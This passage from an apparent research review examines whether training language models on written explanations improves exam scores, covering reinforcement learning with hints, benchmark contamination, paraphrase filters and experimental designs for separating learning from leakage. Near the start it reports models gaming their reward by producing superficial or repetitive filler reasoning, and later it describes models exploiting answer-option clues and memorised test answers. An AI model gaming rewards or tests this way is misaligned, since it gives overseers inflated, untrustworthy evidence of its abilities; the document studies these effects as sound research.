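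The better transfer is hard to attribute to the reasoning. The Dr. GRPO model shortened its explanations until many were superficial. For example, it would pick an idea for being more recent when neither description gave a date. The model trained with rewards alone stopped writing reasoning partway through training. After the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its answer. Both models learned to predict winners through the reward while their explanations became filler.

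Training on the 170 explanations before using DAPO prevented this collapse and made the responses more readable, with coherent reasoning throughout, but it did not raise accuracy on the main test.

Predicting research success is like Su and colleagues' dementia task in that the text often doesn't determine the outcome. Mule and colleagues point out that researchers often understand why one method won only after seeing the results. The result on predicting research success is therefore weaker evidence about exams than the medical studies are.

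### Adding an explanation before the rewards

Cohen and Hope (2026), in *MUSE*, tested whether training on explanations still makes a difference when reinforcement learning follows. They extracted 32,557 examples from scientific papers, each with a technical problem, the researchers' solution and their stated reason for choosing it. One copy of each model learned to write the solution, and another learned to write the reason and then the solution. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning, with rewards mostly from a judge model that compared their solutions with the originals.

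GPT-5 scored the results for 156 new problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Including the reason raised Qwen3-32B's score for novelty from 3.09 to 3.80 and for technical detail from 3.22 to 4.05. It made no significant difference to the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

However, Qwen3-32B had scored 4.21 for novelty and 4.53 for technical detail before this training. Training on solutions alone lowered its scores, and including the reasons recovered a little under two-thirds of the loss. An audit of the finished collection also found that only 74% of the reasons were the researchers' own justification for the solution. Since the task has no single correct answer and a model did the scoring, the experiment offers only indirect evidence about exam accuracy.

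### Questions the model cannot yet solve

Learning from rewards depends on the model sometimes reaching the right answer. If its chance of success on a question is 1%, eight attempts will all fail about 92% of the time, and the model will usually learn nothing from that question. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses supplied explanations as temporary hints for such questions.

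The model first attempts each question without hints. If every attempt fails, the model is shown the opening part of a reference solution on the next pass through the data, and more of it after further failures. The hint shrinks again once the model succeeds unaided. A response written with a hint is added to the training data only if it scores higher than every unaided attempt. The model then learns to produce that response from the question alone, because it will not have hints in the exam.

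The benefit is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the chance of success without a hint and *s* the chance with one. With *K* unaided attempts and $K_g$ guided ones, the chance of finding at least one correct response is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^K (1-s)^{K_g}$$

If an unaided attempt is correct 1% of the time (*p*) and an attempt with a hint is correct 20% of the time (*s*), four attempts of each kind have about a 61% chance (*P*) of producing at least one correct response. Eight unaided attempts have only about an 8% chance. Hints stop improving the chance of success once the model does as well without them.

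Phan and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which each hard problem required four difficult decisions. The reference solutions were deliberately wrong about three of the eight types of difficult decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 99.1% on new easy problems but stayed at 0% on hard ones. Adding direct training on the reference solutions raised that to only 12.8%, because the model also copied their mistakes. With temporary hints, the model reached 99.5% on hard problems after accepting an average of only 7.4 guided responses per run. When the model always saw the full solution in training, it learned to copy the answer and scored 1% without the solution, no better than chance.

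The gains with real language models were smaller. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems. It averaged 19.7% on four mathematics tests after ordinary reinforcement learning and 26.8% after training with hints. Hints also raised its score from 45.0% to 51.2% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 28.0% to 30.8% on MMLU-Pro. Before training, the model scored 44.8% on ARC and 28.8% on MMLU-Pro, so ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics had barely changed either score.

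Another experiment compared fine-tuning on written explanations with using explanations as hints during reinforcement learning. Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, scored 41.1% on a set of visual mathematics questions before training, 64.1% after fine-tuning, and 73.7% after reinforcement learning with hints.

On a four-option exam, a model that guesses at random will fail all eight attempts only about 10% of the time, so complete failure is less common than on open-ended questions. It still happens when a model is confidently wrong, as with the 48 MedQA questions that Jiang and colleagues' student model never answered correctly before its training. When a guess succeeds, the reward may reinforce an invented reason along with the correct letter. If the model has never learned that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, rewarding a lucky answer does little to teach it that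 fact, whereas a supplied explanation can state it in one sentence.

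## How can contamination look like a gain from explanations?

An explanation can teach a model a fact, but it can also contain the answer to a test question. If explanations include more of the test than bare answers do, a model trained on them will score higher even if it has learned nothing that applies to other questions. Leaked test questions have raised scores by ten points or more in several experiments. Those experiments did not compare bare answers with explanations of the same leaked questions, so nobody knows how large the false gain from explanations typically is.

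### From a question bank to a test score

Suppose that a publisher's question bank contains the car question, and an exam board puts it in a test. The bank also contains the similar question about a cyclist, which ends up in a researcher's training data:

> A cyclist rides 30 km in 2 hours and then 18 km in 1 hour. What is her average speed?
> (A) 15 km/h  (B) 16.5 km/h  (C) 18 km/h  (D) 16 km/h

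The bank supplies this explanation:

> As with the car that went 150 km in two hours and 90 km in the next hour, divide the total distance by the total time. That gave 240 ÷ 3 = 80, and here it gives 48 ÷ 3 = 16.

The researcher trains one copy of a model on the letter D and another on the explanation followed by D. Both copies are trained on the same kind of problem, but only the second copy's training text includes the car's average speed, 80 km/h. In the exam, the second copy can connect 150 km and 90 km with 80 and choose B without dividing. The researcher then counts this answer as a benefit of training on explanations. If the exam had used different numbers, the model would have had to do the calculation.

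A researcher who compares only the training questions with the test will miss the leak, because it is in the explanation. Even a comparison of the full text may miss it, because the explanation and the car question share no more than three words in a row.

### When the leak does not cancel out

In a matched comparison, contamination cancels out only if it raises both scores by the same amount. Let *u* be the share of test questions that leaked into an arm's training, and *b* the average rise in accuracy that the leak causes on those questions. With E for explanations, A for answers only and *G* for the true gain,

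$$G_{\text{observed}} = G + (u_E b_E - u_A b_A)$$

Suppose explanations leak 5% of the test questions and raise accuracy on them from 60% to 100%, while answers alone leak none. The false gain is 0.05 × 40, or 2 percentage points, which is half the gain that Lu and colleagues found on ScienceQA.

Contamination can also hide a real gain. If both training sets include the same half of the test and both models answer that half perfectly, their scores can differ only on the other half. A true gain of eight points would then appear as about four.

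| Route | What reaches the answer-only arm | What explanations can change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a test question | The question and its answer | They add the working |
| Reworded test question | The same content in other words | They can restore details that the rewording left out |
| Related question from the same bank | Only the related question's answer | They can add the answer to the test question |
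| Teacher that has memorised the test | Nothing, if the answers come from a separate key | They can include test material that the teacher reproduces |
| Base model that has seen the test | Whatever the model already remembers | They can help the model recall a solution or overwrite it |

### Leaks in real training data

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare several training sets with well-known tests. It found that 79 of the 5,000 test questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, had a reworded version in MATH's own training set. For example, one test question asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training question asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. MathInstruct, a larger training set that draws on MATH, had reworded versions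 of 769 of the test questions, or 15.4%.

Reworded versions of 76 MMLU test questions also appeared in a collection of training text with explanations. One MMLU question asks what meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich. The training text describes the sandwich, including its corned beef, and then asks which meat it contains. Training on the answer alone would leak the same fact. Even if the overlap turned all 76 answers from wrong to right, the MMLU score would rise by only about half a point.

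Text written by a teacher model can contain test questions that nobody meant to include. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples written by an OpenAI model, contains reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test. The teacher may have memorised HumanEval, but some matches could be coincidence, such as one that asks for the sum of all numbers from 1 to *n*, a common beginner's exercise. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) argue that fragments of solutions, online discussions and teacher-written examples can remain after developers remove exact copies, but they do not measure how often this happens.

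Spiesberger and colleagues ran a larger search on Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public. They searched all of its fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data, and found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, and of 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site. They defined duplicates broadly, including training tasks that are more general than the test problem but have the same solution, so some would count as ordinary practice under a narrower definition. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Olmo's developers have since corrected this.

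### Why word-matching filters miss paraphrases

Developers often remove training text that shares a long run of words with a test question. GPT-3's developers, for example, looked for runs of 13 words. A filter for ten matching words in a row will miss a paraphrase that changes every tenth word.

Yang and colleagues tested a ten-word overlap filter on reworded MMLU questions in algebra, sociology and US history, and it caught none of them. It also produced false positives. For example, two unrelated algebra questions can match just because both have the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True".

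Another kind of filter turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then flags pairs that are more similar than a chosen threshold. But different algebra questions closely resemble each other, so a threshold high enough to tell them apart will miss many reworded sociology questions. Yang and colleagues got better results by using this kind of filter to find the closest candidates, then asking GPT-4 whether each pair were reworded versions of the same question.

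Filters have not improved much since. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the filters that developers describe for several well-known models, including recent ones, on the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. These are programming problems, so the rates for exam questions may differ. Still, a developer's report that it removed matching word sequences is little evidence that no paraphrases remain.

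### How far leaked questions raise scores

Leaked test questions can greatly raise scores even without explanations. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on reworded versions of the MMLU test questions for 16 passes, and its score on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. MMLU has no worked solutions, so the gain presumably came from the questions and answers alone. If both training sets contain reworded test questions, the answer-only set may be as contaminated as the set with explanations.

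Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of leaking test questions together with reasoning traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of traces and tested it on six mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training data | Average of six benchmarks | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.47% | 34.01% |
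| 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the six benchmarks | 53.27% | 44.49% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.18% | 37.50% |

The contaminated set had only 13,735 examples, so the 10.8-point gain over the model trained on 15,000 clean examples cannot come from having more data. On Minerva Math, a set of quantitative problems, the contaminated model even beat the one trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

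The study took the traces for its contaminated training sets from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, which had up to 64 attempts at each question. If every attempt failed, the researchers used one of the wrong ones. QwQ-32B solved only 57% of the Minerva questions, so many of the leaked traces on that test ended in a wrong answer. An answer-only arm trained on the official answers would have had the correct one for every question, so it might not have gained less from the leak.

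Spiesberger and colleagues tested an amount of contamination closer to what they had found in Olmo 3's data. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates of each of 125 questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. After ten passes, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on another 125 MuSR questions than the same models trained on clean data. The result was less clear for Olmo 3, because part of the difference came from the cleanly trained model's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

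The effect also depends on the test. In a separate experiment on ZebraLogic, training Olmo 3 on altered versions of the puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered versions lowered its score by more than eight points. These results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training had already included many of the original puzzles.

### Base models that have already seen the test

A researcher can remove every trace of a test from the fine-tuning data and still start from a model that has already been trained on it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), an audit from November, checked four public base models on 20 benchmarks. It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let the model keep writing after it had answered. It counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the question's full text, options and correct answer, none of which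 appeared in the prompt.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a test that several studies of explanations have used. It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of a set of GPQA questions, but only 6.9% of MMLU and none of MATH-500. The other three models reproduced no OpenBookQA questions and at most 5.1% of GSM8K.

The audit proves that ERNIE had seen these questions, but it doesn't measure how much this raised the model's score. The auditors counted every leaked question as wrong, which lowered ERNIE's OpenBookQA score from 98.6% to 14.2%. But the leaked questions made up 85.4% of the test, so the highest possible score was 14.6%. ERNIE answered about 97% of the remaining questions correctly, nearly the same as its 99% on the leaked ones. It may have been able to answer most of the leaked questions without having seen them, or it may also have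 seen the remaining questions without reproducing them. The gap was wider on GSM8K, where ERNIE answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and 86% of the rest.

Fine-tuning can change how much of a memorised test a model remembers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Scores stayed low with up to about ten copies and rose sharply at around 100. When the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none of them, however many copies of the original test they had seen.

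Differences in size and prior ability could explain the apparent conflict between this result and the large effect of reworded questions on Llama 2. Llama 2 is more than twenty times as large as the biggest model in the MATH experiment and had some ability in the subjects before it saw the test. The models in the MATH experiment had almost no ability to solve such problems, so they could succeed only by reciting a solution.

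Schaeffer and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training questions. The loss on the test's reference solutions fell for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, as expected if the practice was useful. It did not change for models that had seen ten copies, and it rose for those that had seen more. Yet when the test questions were given new numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 settings. The models improved on new problems while forgetting the solutions they had memorised.

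This forgetting could bias a comparison between answers and explanations in either direction. Long explanations contain many more tokens than single-letter answers, so training on them might overwrite more of what the model had memorised. The model trained on explanations would then lose points that the answer-only model keeps, and explanations would look less useful than they are.

However, answer-only training can stop a model from writing out solutions, as it probably did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If some of a model's original score came from memorised solutions, the model trained only on answers could no longer use them, and explanations would look more helpful than they are. Schaeffer and colleagues did not fine-tune any models on answers alone, so their experiment can't show which bias is larger.

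Later training does not always remove the effect of a leak. Wang and colleagues trained a contaminated 7-billion-parameter model on clean data for another four passes, and its average score stayed at about 47%, compared with 38% for a model that was never trained on the test questions. The contaminated model's size and the stage of training at which the leak occurred could both explain why the benefit lasted.

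Short answers should also be easier to recall than long solutions. In the largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on 316 copies of the test, choosing tokens more randomly reduced accuracy by about 45% on problems with solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on problems with 400-token solutions. When the model always chose the most probable token, length made little difference.

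Memorising an answer letter may therefore help a model that answers directly more than memorising a full solution helps a model that must write it out. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), a study of when written reasoning improves answers, makes the related point that if a model has memorised a test's answers, direct answering should close some of the gap with written reasoning, because the model no longer has to work the answers out. Contamination in the base model could then hide a real benefit of explanations.

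Wang and colleagues also found that current contamination detectors are unreliable for reasoning models.

### Practice without leaked questions

Task familiarity, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguish from leaked test data, can also raise scores. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three grade-school mathematics problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may solve it by following a familiar pattern.

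An answer-only arm controls for only part of this familiarity. Both models are trained on the exam's subjects and question types, but the answer-only model is trained to choose a letter, while the explanation model is trained to write solutions. If the researcher tests both with written reasoning, only the explanation model has been trained to do what the test requires. Its advantage may be useful in an exam, but it doesn't show that the explanations taught the model new facts or methods.

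*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) suggests that task familiarity can account for most of an apparent improvement. In direct tests, fine-tuned models scored an average of 27% higher than their base models. The difference nearly disappeared when all the models first went through reinforcement learning on the test task. On average, the base model then did as well as its fine-tuned versions and better than several of them.

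DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces, kept its lead over a base model when both had equal practice on the task. This is some evidence that teacher-written explanations can teach more than familiarity with a task. But the base model was not trained on bare answers to the same questions. Equal practice also would not remove any advantage DeepSeek-R1-Distill gained from test questions hidden in the teacher's traces.

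In some experiments, training on leaked questions seems to work mostly as practice. Spiesberger and colleagues split two tests in half and trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of one half of each, with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5.

| Test | Before training | Half used in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |

On MBPP, the model gained about 17 points on the problems it had trained on but only 2 on the others, which is consistent with memorising particular solutions. On MuSR, it gained about as much on unseen questions as on those it had trained on, so memorising individual answers probably contributed little. Training on semantic duplicates of the MuSR questions produced almost the same gains as training on exact copies.

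Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR result shallow generalization because accuracy did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles. But Olmo 3 scored only slightly above chance on those puzzles before and after training, so they may have been too hard to show any improvement.

The researchers also argue that similarity of topic alone cannot explain the gain, because training on the most similar text already in Olmo 3's data barely changed the MuSR score. But they found nothing in that text that resembled a MuSR question, so it would have given the model no practice with MuSR's format. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of leaked content from the effect of practice.

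### Gains from reinforcement learning

Contamination could also make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. Suppose a base model has memorised a test answer but gives it in only one attempt out of eight. Rewards for correct answers will make that response more common, and the rising score will look like better reasoning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that contamination has made some reported reinforcement learning results unreliable. They check for memorisation by giving a model the first part of a test question and measuring how closely its continuation matches the rest.

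Test questions can also first appear during reinforcement learning, and Wang and colleagues tested this case. They fine-tuned models on clean reasoning traces, then ran short rounds of reinforcement learning with and without test questions in the training data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 39.7% with the test questions and 40.5% without them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 37.6% with them and 35.4% without. The researchers found no significant score inflation from contamination at this stage.

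By contrast, when Wang and colleagues added half of the test questions, with reasoning traces, to the earlier fine-tuning data, Qwen's average rose from 38.4% to 47.2%. In short training runs, a model may therefore learn much more of a test by imitating complete traces than by learning from rewards. This could distort a comparison of the two methods if both used the same contaminated questions. These results do not rule out the problem that Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe, because rewards alone are enough to bring out test answers that a base model memorised in pretraining.

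## How should an experiment separate learning from contamination?

Comparing two trained models on a public exam shows only the combined effect of learning and contamination. To separate them, a researcher can train several copies of one model on the same questions, deliberately add test questions to some copies' training data, and give every copy the same clean test.

### Five training arms

The five arms below use the same base model, training questions and number of passes through the data. The table shows each arm's target text for the cyclist question, whose answer is D.

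| Arm | Target text |
|---|---|
| Answer-only | D |
| Explanation-first | The question's explanation, then D |
| Answer-first | D, then the question's explanation |
| Swapped explanations | D, then the explanation of a different training question |
| Unrelated text | D, then a passage of the same length about something outside the exam |

The last two arms put the extra text after the answer because Wadhwa and colleagues' student models failed badly when they had to write scrambled text before choosing an answer. If the text came first, a low score would mostly show that writing bad text interferes with answering during the test.

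Together with the answer-only arm, these arms split the answer-first gain into three parts. With *S* for accuracy when answering directly,

$$S_{\text{first}} - S_{\text{only}} = (S_{\text{first}} - S_{\text{swapped}}) + (S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{unrelated}}) + (S_{\text{unrelated}} - S_{\text{only}})$$

Suppose the four arms score 63% (answer-first), 61% (swapped), 59% (unrelated) and 60% (answer-only). Matching each explanation to its question adds two points, and the explanations' content adds another two, whichever question they follow. The extra length lowers the score by one point, which leaves a net gain of three points over answer-only training.

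Swapping explanations between questions removes nothing from the training data, so the model still trains on the sentence that reveals the car's average speed, now attached to a different question. The middle part of the sum therefore combines the effects of useful facts and leaked test answers. Separating them requires either a test set whose answers don't appear in the training data or an experiment that leaks some answers on purpose.

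The unrelated passages should be ordinary prose. Unlike the blank sequences that Zhu and colleagues used, prose stays hard to predict, so it competes with the answer for influence on the model's weight updates, much as an explanation does.

### The same test for every arm

Each copy of the model should take the exam twice, once answering directly and once writing out its reasoning. This tests the two combinations of training and test format that most studies omit, including a model trained only on answers that writes out its reasoning.

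For direct answering, the researcher can restrict the model's next token to the option letters, which prevents it from writing out reasoning first or giving an unreadable response. For written reasoning, every arm needs the same prompt, length limit and number of attempts. An explanation-first model was not trained to give a letter immediately, so a low direct score may only reflect the unfamiliar format. The answer-first arm is a fairer measure of what a model learned from the explanations.

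The wording of the prompt can affect exam scores more than the training does. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) found in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* that an earlier prompt for the same exams contained a sample answer whose letter models tended to copy. With a simpler prompt and restricted output, the average score of one medical model, Meditron3-70B, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%.

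It is fairer to give each arm the same number of tuning trials than the same settings, because the best learning rate for a one-letter target may be wrong for a long one. For each arm, the researcher might try three learning rates, each with two numbers of passes through the training data, and pick the combination that scores best on separate validation questions. The researcher then retrains with that combination from fresh random seeds, since the winning trial's score was probably partly luck. With five arms and five seeds, this takes 30 trial runs and 25 final ones.

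### Leaking test questions on purpose

*LeakScale* (2026) treats contamination as an intervention whose effect an experiment can measure, instead of a property to detect afterwards. The same approach works for explanations. The researcher trains a clean copy and a leaked copy in the answer-only arm, and another such pair in an explanation arm. Let *L* be the accuracy of the answer-only arm (*L* for label) and *E* that of the explanation arm. Then

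$$\text{Clean gain} = E_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{clean}}$$

$$\text{Extra leakage} = (E_{\text{leaked}} - E_{\text{clean}}) - (L_{\text{leaked}} - L_{\text{clean}})$$

The two add up to $E_{\text{leaked}} - L_{\text{leaked}}$, the gain that a researcher unaware of the leak would report. Here is an invented example.

| | Answer-only (*L*) | With explanations (*E*) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
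| Clean training data | 60% | 63% | 3 |
| Leaked training data | 70% | 78% | 8 |
| Rise caused by the leak | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Three points of the apparent eight-point gain come from learning and five come from leakage. The leak also adds ten points to both arms, but these cancel out when the arms are compared.

The leaked questions should replace ordinary training questions, so that both copies train on the same number of examples. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) follows this rule when it compares a contaminated model with a clean counterpart. Each leaked question comes with its letter in the answer-only arm and with its explanation and letter in the explanation arm. A second version could imitate the cyclist example by leaving the test questions out of both arms and hiding their answers in explanations of other questions. The answer-only arm then receives no leak, so the whole rise in *E* counts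 as extra leakage.

Leaking only a random half of the test also helps. Suppose the explanation arm improves by 15 points on the leaked half and by 4 on the other half. The 4 points come from practice with that kind of question, which may also have happened with MuSR's long stories, and the other 11 come from having seen the leaked questions. *LeakScale* goes further by giving each family of tasks both an exposed and an unexposed result, from separately trained copies of the model. An exam experiment could do the same by leaking one half of the test to one copy and the other half to a second copy, so that the difficulty of the questions cannot explain the difference.

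Deliberately leaking test questions into a model's training data doesn't always raise its accuracy on them. For an experiment on ARC's science questions, *CleanScore* (2026) required in advance that accuracy on the leaked wording rise by at least five points more than on untouched questions. It fell by 22 points instead, so the researchers had to change the leaked training text and run the study again. Without that check, they could have mistaken a failed leak for evidence that leaks do no harm.

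*CleanScore* also shows why researchers should not look only at the questions that improved. After a leak of grade-school mathematics problems, a model newly solved 25 of them in the leaked wording. Its accuracy on fresh wordings of the same 25 rose by 40 points, but this is not strong evidence that the leak carried over, because a model that happens to improve on one wording of a problem will often improve on another too. After allowing for this, the remaining difference of 15 points was not statistically significant. Comparing all the leaked questions with all the untouched ones avoids the problem, because the leaked questions were chosen at random.

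The five points in the invented example apply only to that amount and kind of leak, so a researcher cannot subtract them from a published gain when the leak is unknown. The researcher can instead repeat the experiment with smaller and larger leaks to see how large a leak would be needed to produce the published gain.

### Where clean questions come from

Both formulas need a test that was clean to begin with.

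| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exams written after the model's training data ended | Real exam questions with official answers | Few questions per exam; some may be reused |
| Private questions | The researcher controls who sees them | Expensive to write; each use can expose them |
| Invented facts | No earlier text can contain the answers | They do not test knowledge of a real subject |
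| Altered versions of old questions | Cheap, and available in large numbers | The model may still benefit from the leak, or the answer may change |

Three dates matter when an experiment uses a new exam: when the base model's training data ended, when the training data ended for the teacher (the model that writes the explanations), and when the researcher collected the training questions. The teacher is often newer than the base model, so its training data may include the exam even if the base model's data doesn't.

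Contamination detectors cannot replace these dates. Lasik and colleagues applied one to the 2015, 2020 and 2026 editions of two Polish medical exams, expecting much less contamination in the newest. For Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, the detector estimated contamination of 17.5% to 18% in the 2015 exams and 13.5% to 18% in the 2026 exams. Either the 2026 exams reused many older questions or the detector gives false positives.

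Writing private test questions is expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, put the cost of GPQA's 448 expert-written questions at more than $120,000, or about $270 each. At that rate, 980 questions would cost more than $260,000. Licensed practice exams are cheaper, and Fernandes and colleagues kept their licensed bar questions out of their public release. But anyone can buy that exam, so it is less private than a test that only the researchers have.

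Invented facts, such as the made-up events in FictionalQA, give the strongest guarantee that a model has not seen the material before. They can test whether a model learns a fact from an explanation, but they cannot show whether explanations help it use the medicine or law it already knows, as most exams require.

### Altering old questions

Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of altering questions, using five benchmarks and ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. They used three detection methods to choose models that appeared uncontaminated, then leaked each benchmark to them in two ways. The mild leak was one pass of training on the test mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples, and the intensive leak was three passes on the test alone.

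They judged each alteration by its fidelity and resistance. Fidelity is the share of questions that a clean model gets right in both the original and altered versions or wrong in both. Resistance is the share of altered questions for which training the model on the original test doesn't change whether it answers correctly. The table gives some of their results for MMLU.

| Version of MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance, mild leak | Resistance, intensive leak |
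|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translated into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Six changes combined, including new context and reworded options | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions that ask for analysis of the same concepts | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Replacing words with synonyms and translating questions gave almost no protection against contamination on MMLU. Of the 16 methods that keep a question's meaning, none was significantly more resistant to contamination than the unaltered test on all five benchmarks. Writing new questions about the same concepts worked much better on the two benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried it, but fidelity was low.

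Some alterations also make the original answer invalid. One method turned the question "At what age can you vote?" into a longer one about the United States, so the original answer was no longer correct. Another turned a simple question about the products of a chemical reaction into a request to compare that reaction with others.

Low fidelity is less of a problem for comparing training on explanations with training on answers than for keeping an old benchmark in use. Both arms take the same altered test, so it doesn't have to be as hard as the original, as long as its answers are correct. High resistance matters more, but the measure counts every change in correctness after the leak, including changes due to ordinary practice or chance. On GSM8K, resistance stayed between about 0.73 and 0.77 for every method, and some of the changes behind those scores may be unrelated to memorization.

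Rewording the questions removed the whole advantage of Schaeffer and colleagues' small models, but those models could only reproduce memorised answers. For calculation questions, new numbers are a better safeguard than new wording because they make the memorised answer wrong. A program can change the distances and times in the car question and work out the new answer, but there is no equally easy method for factual questions.

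Researchers can also compare a model's scores on the original questions with its scores on paraphrased versions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses this comparison because a model with the skill should do equally well on both versions, while a model that memorised the published questions should do better on the originals. A larger gap for a model trained on explanations than for a matched model trained on answers alone would suggest extra leakage. A small gap is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, since leakage may have raised both scores.

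### Changing the format

Lasik and colleagues changed what the model had to do instead of how the question was worded. They collected 38,431 five-option questions from Polish medical, dental, pharmacy and laboratory exams and altered about two-thirds of them. In some, the model had to list every true statement instead of choosing a ready-made combination. In others, it had to find every correct option. In a third group, they replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct", and in a fourth, they removed the options.

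The best of the 21 models was Qwen3.5-122B, and its score dropped 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 points on the Polish ones. Lasik and colleagues found little sign of contamination and concluded that ordinary multiple-choice scores do not reliably reflect medical competence.

Part of the drop must come from the harder task, so the drop does not measure how much of the original score was false. Blind guessing is right 20% of the time when choosing among five options, but only about 3% of the time when deciding which of five statements are true. A doctor who took both versions would probably score lower on the second too.

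MediPhi-Instruct gained 3.8 points on the altered Polish exams for the wrong reason. It tended to choose "None of the answers is correct", which was the right choice for every question in that group. Adding questions that offer this option alongside a correct answer would have revealed the tendency.

Another model had to grade the answers to the open-ended questions. Its agreement with medical experts was 0.649, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It often relied on overlap with the reference answer, which could favour the models trained on explanations if they have learned to write in the style of the answer key.

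To compare training on explanations with training on answers alone, researchers should measure the gain from explanations on both the original multiple-choice exam and its open-ended version, rather than the drop in total score between the two. If explanations add four points in both formats, the gain probably does not depend on the answer options. If the gain disappears in the open-ended version, the explanations may have taught the model how to choose among options.

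### Taking away the question

Another check for shortcuts is to show the model only the answer options. In the car question, 82.5 is the only option with a decimal. A model that has learned something about how examiners write wrong answers could use that clue without reading about the trip.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three tests, both with the question text and with only the answer options. All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Written reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when the question was present (the paper's introduction gives 27), but in only 15 of 36 with the options alone.

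Some successes came from flaws in the test. One question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

Others required real knowledge. The models ruled out options that stated something false, or inferred the question. On ARC, their guessed question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when their answer was correct and 9% when it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question is not always a flaw. They could not rule out that models remembered some questions from training, although no guessed question matched the original word for word.

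A comparison of training on explanations with training on answers should again use the difference between the arms. Suppose the explanation arm leads by four points on full questions. If the arms tie when the models see only the options, clues in the options are unlikely to explain the lead. If the explanation arm still leads by four points, the researcher should read its reasoning and check for clues such as the repeated wrong option in FictionalQA. Running the options-only test on both leaked and untouched questions also checks for memorisation, because a model may recognise a leaked question by its options.

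### How many questions

On a test of 200 questions, a model with an accuracy of 52%, close to the trained Llama 3 average on the bar exam, has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{200}} = 0.035$$

or 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about seven points either way, so a four-point gain would be hard to see.

A paired comparison is more precise because both arms answer the same questions. Questions that both arms get right or both get wrong don't show which arm is better. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the explanation arm gets right, *c* the number that only the answer-only arm gets right, and *n* the total number of questions. The gain is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$.

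Suppose the arms disagree on correctness for 20% of questions, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of four points at the usual 5% significance level. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of questions. For a small gain δ and a disagreement rate $p_d$, it is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, p_d}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.20}{0.04^2} = 980$$

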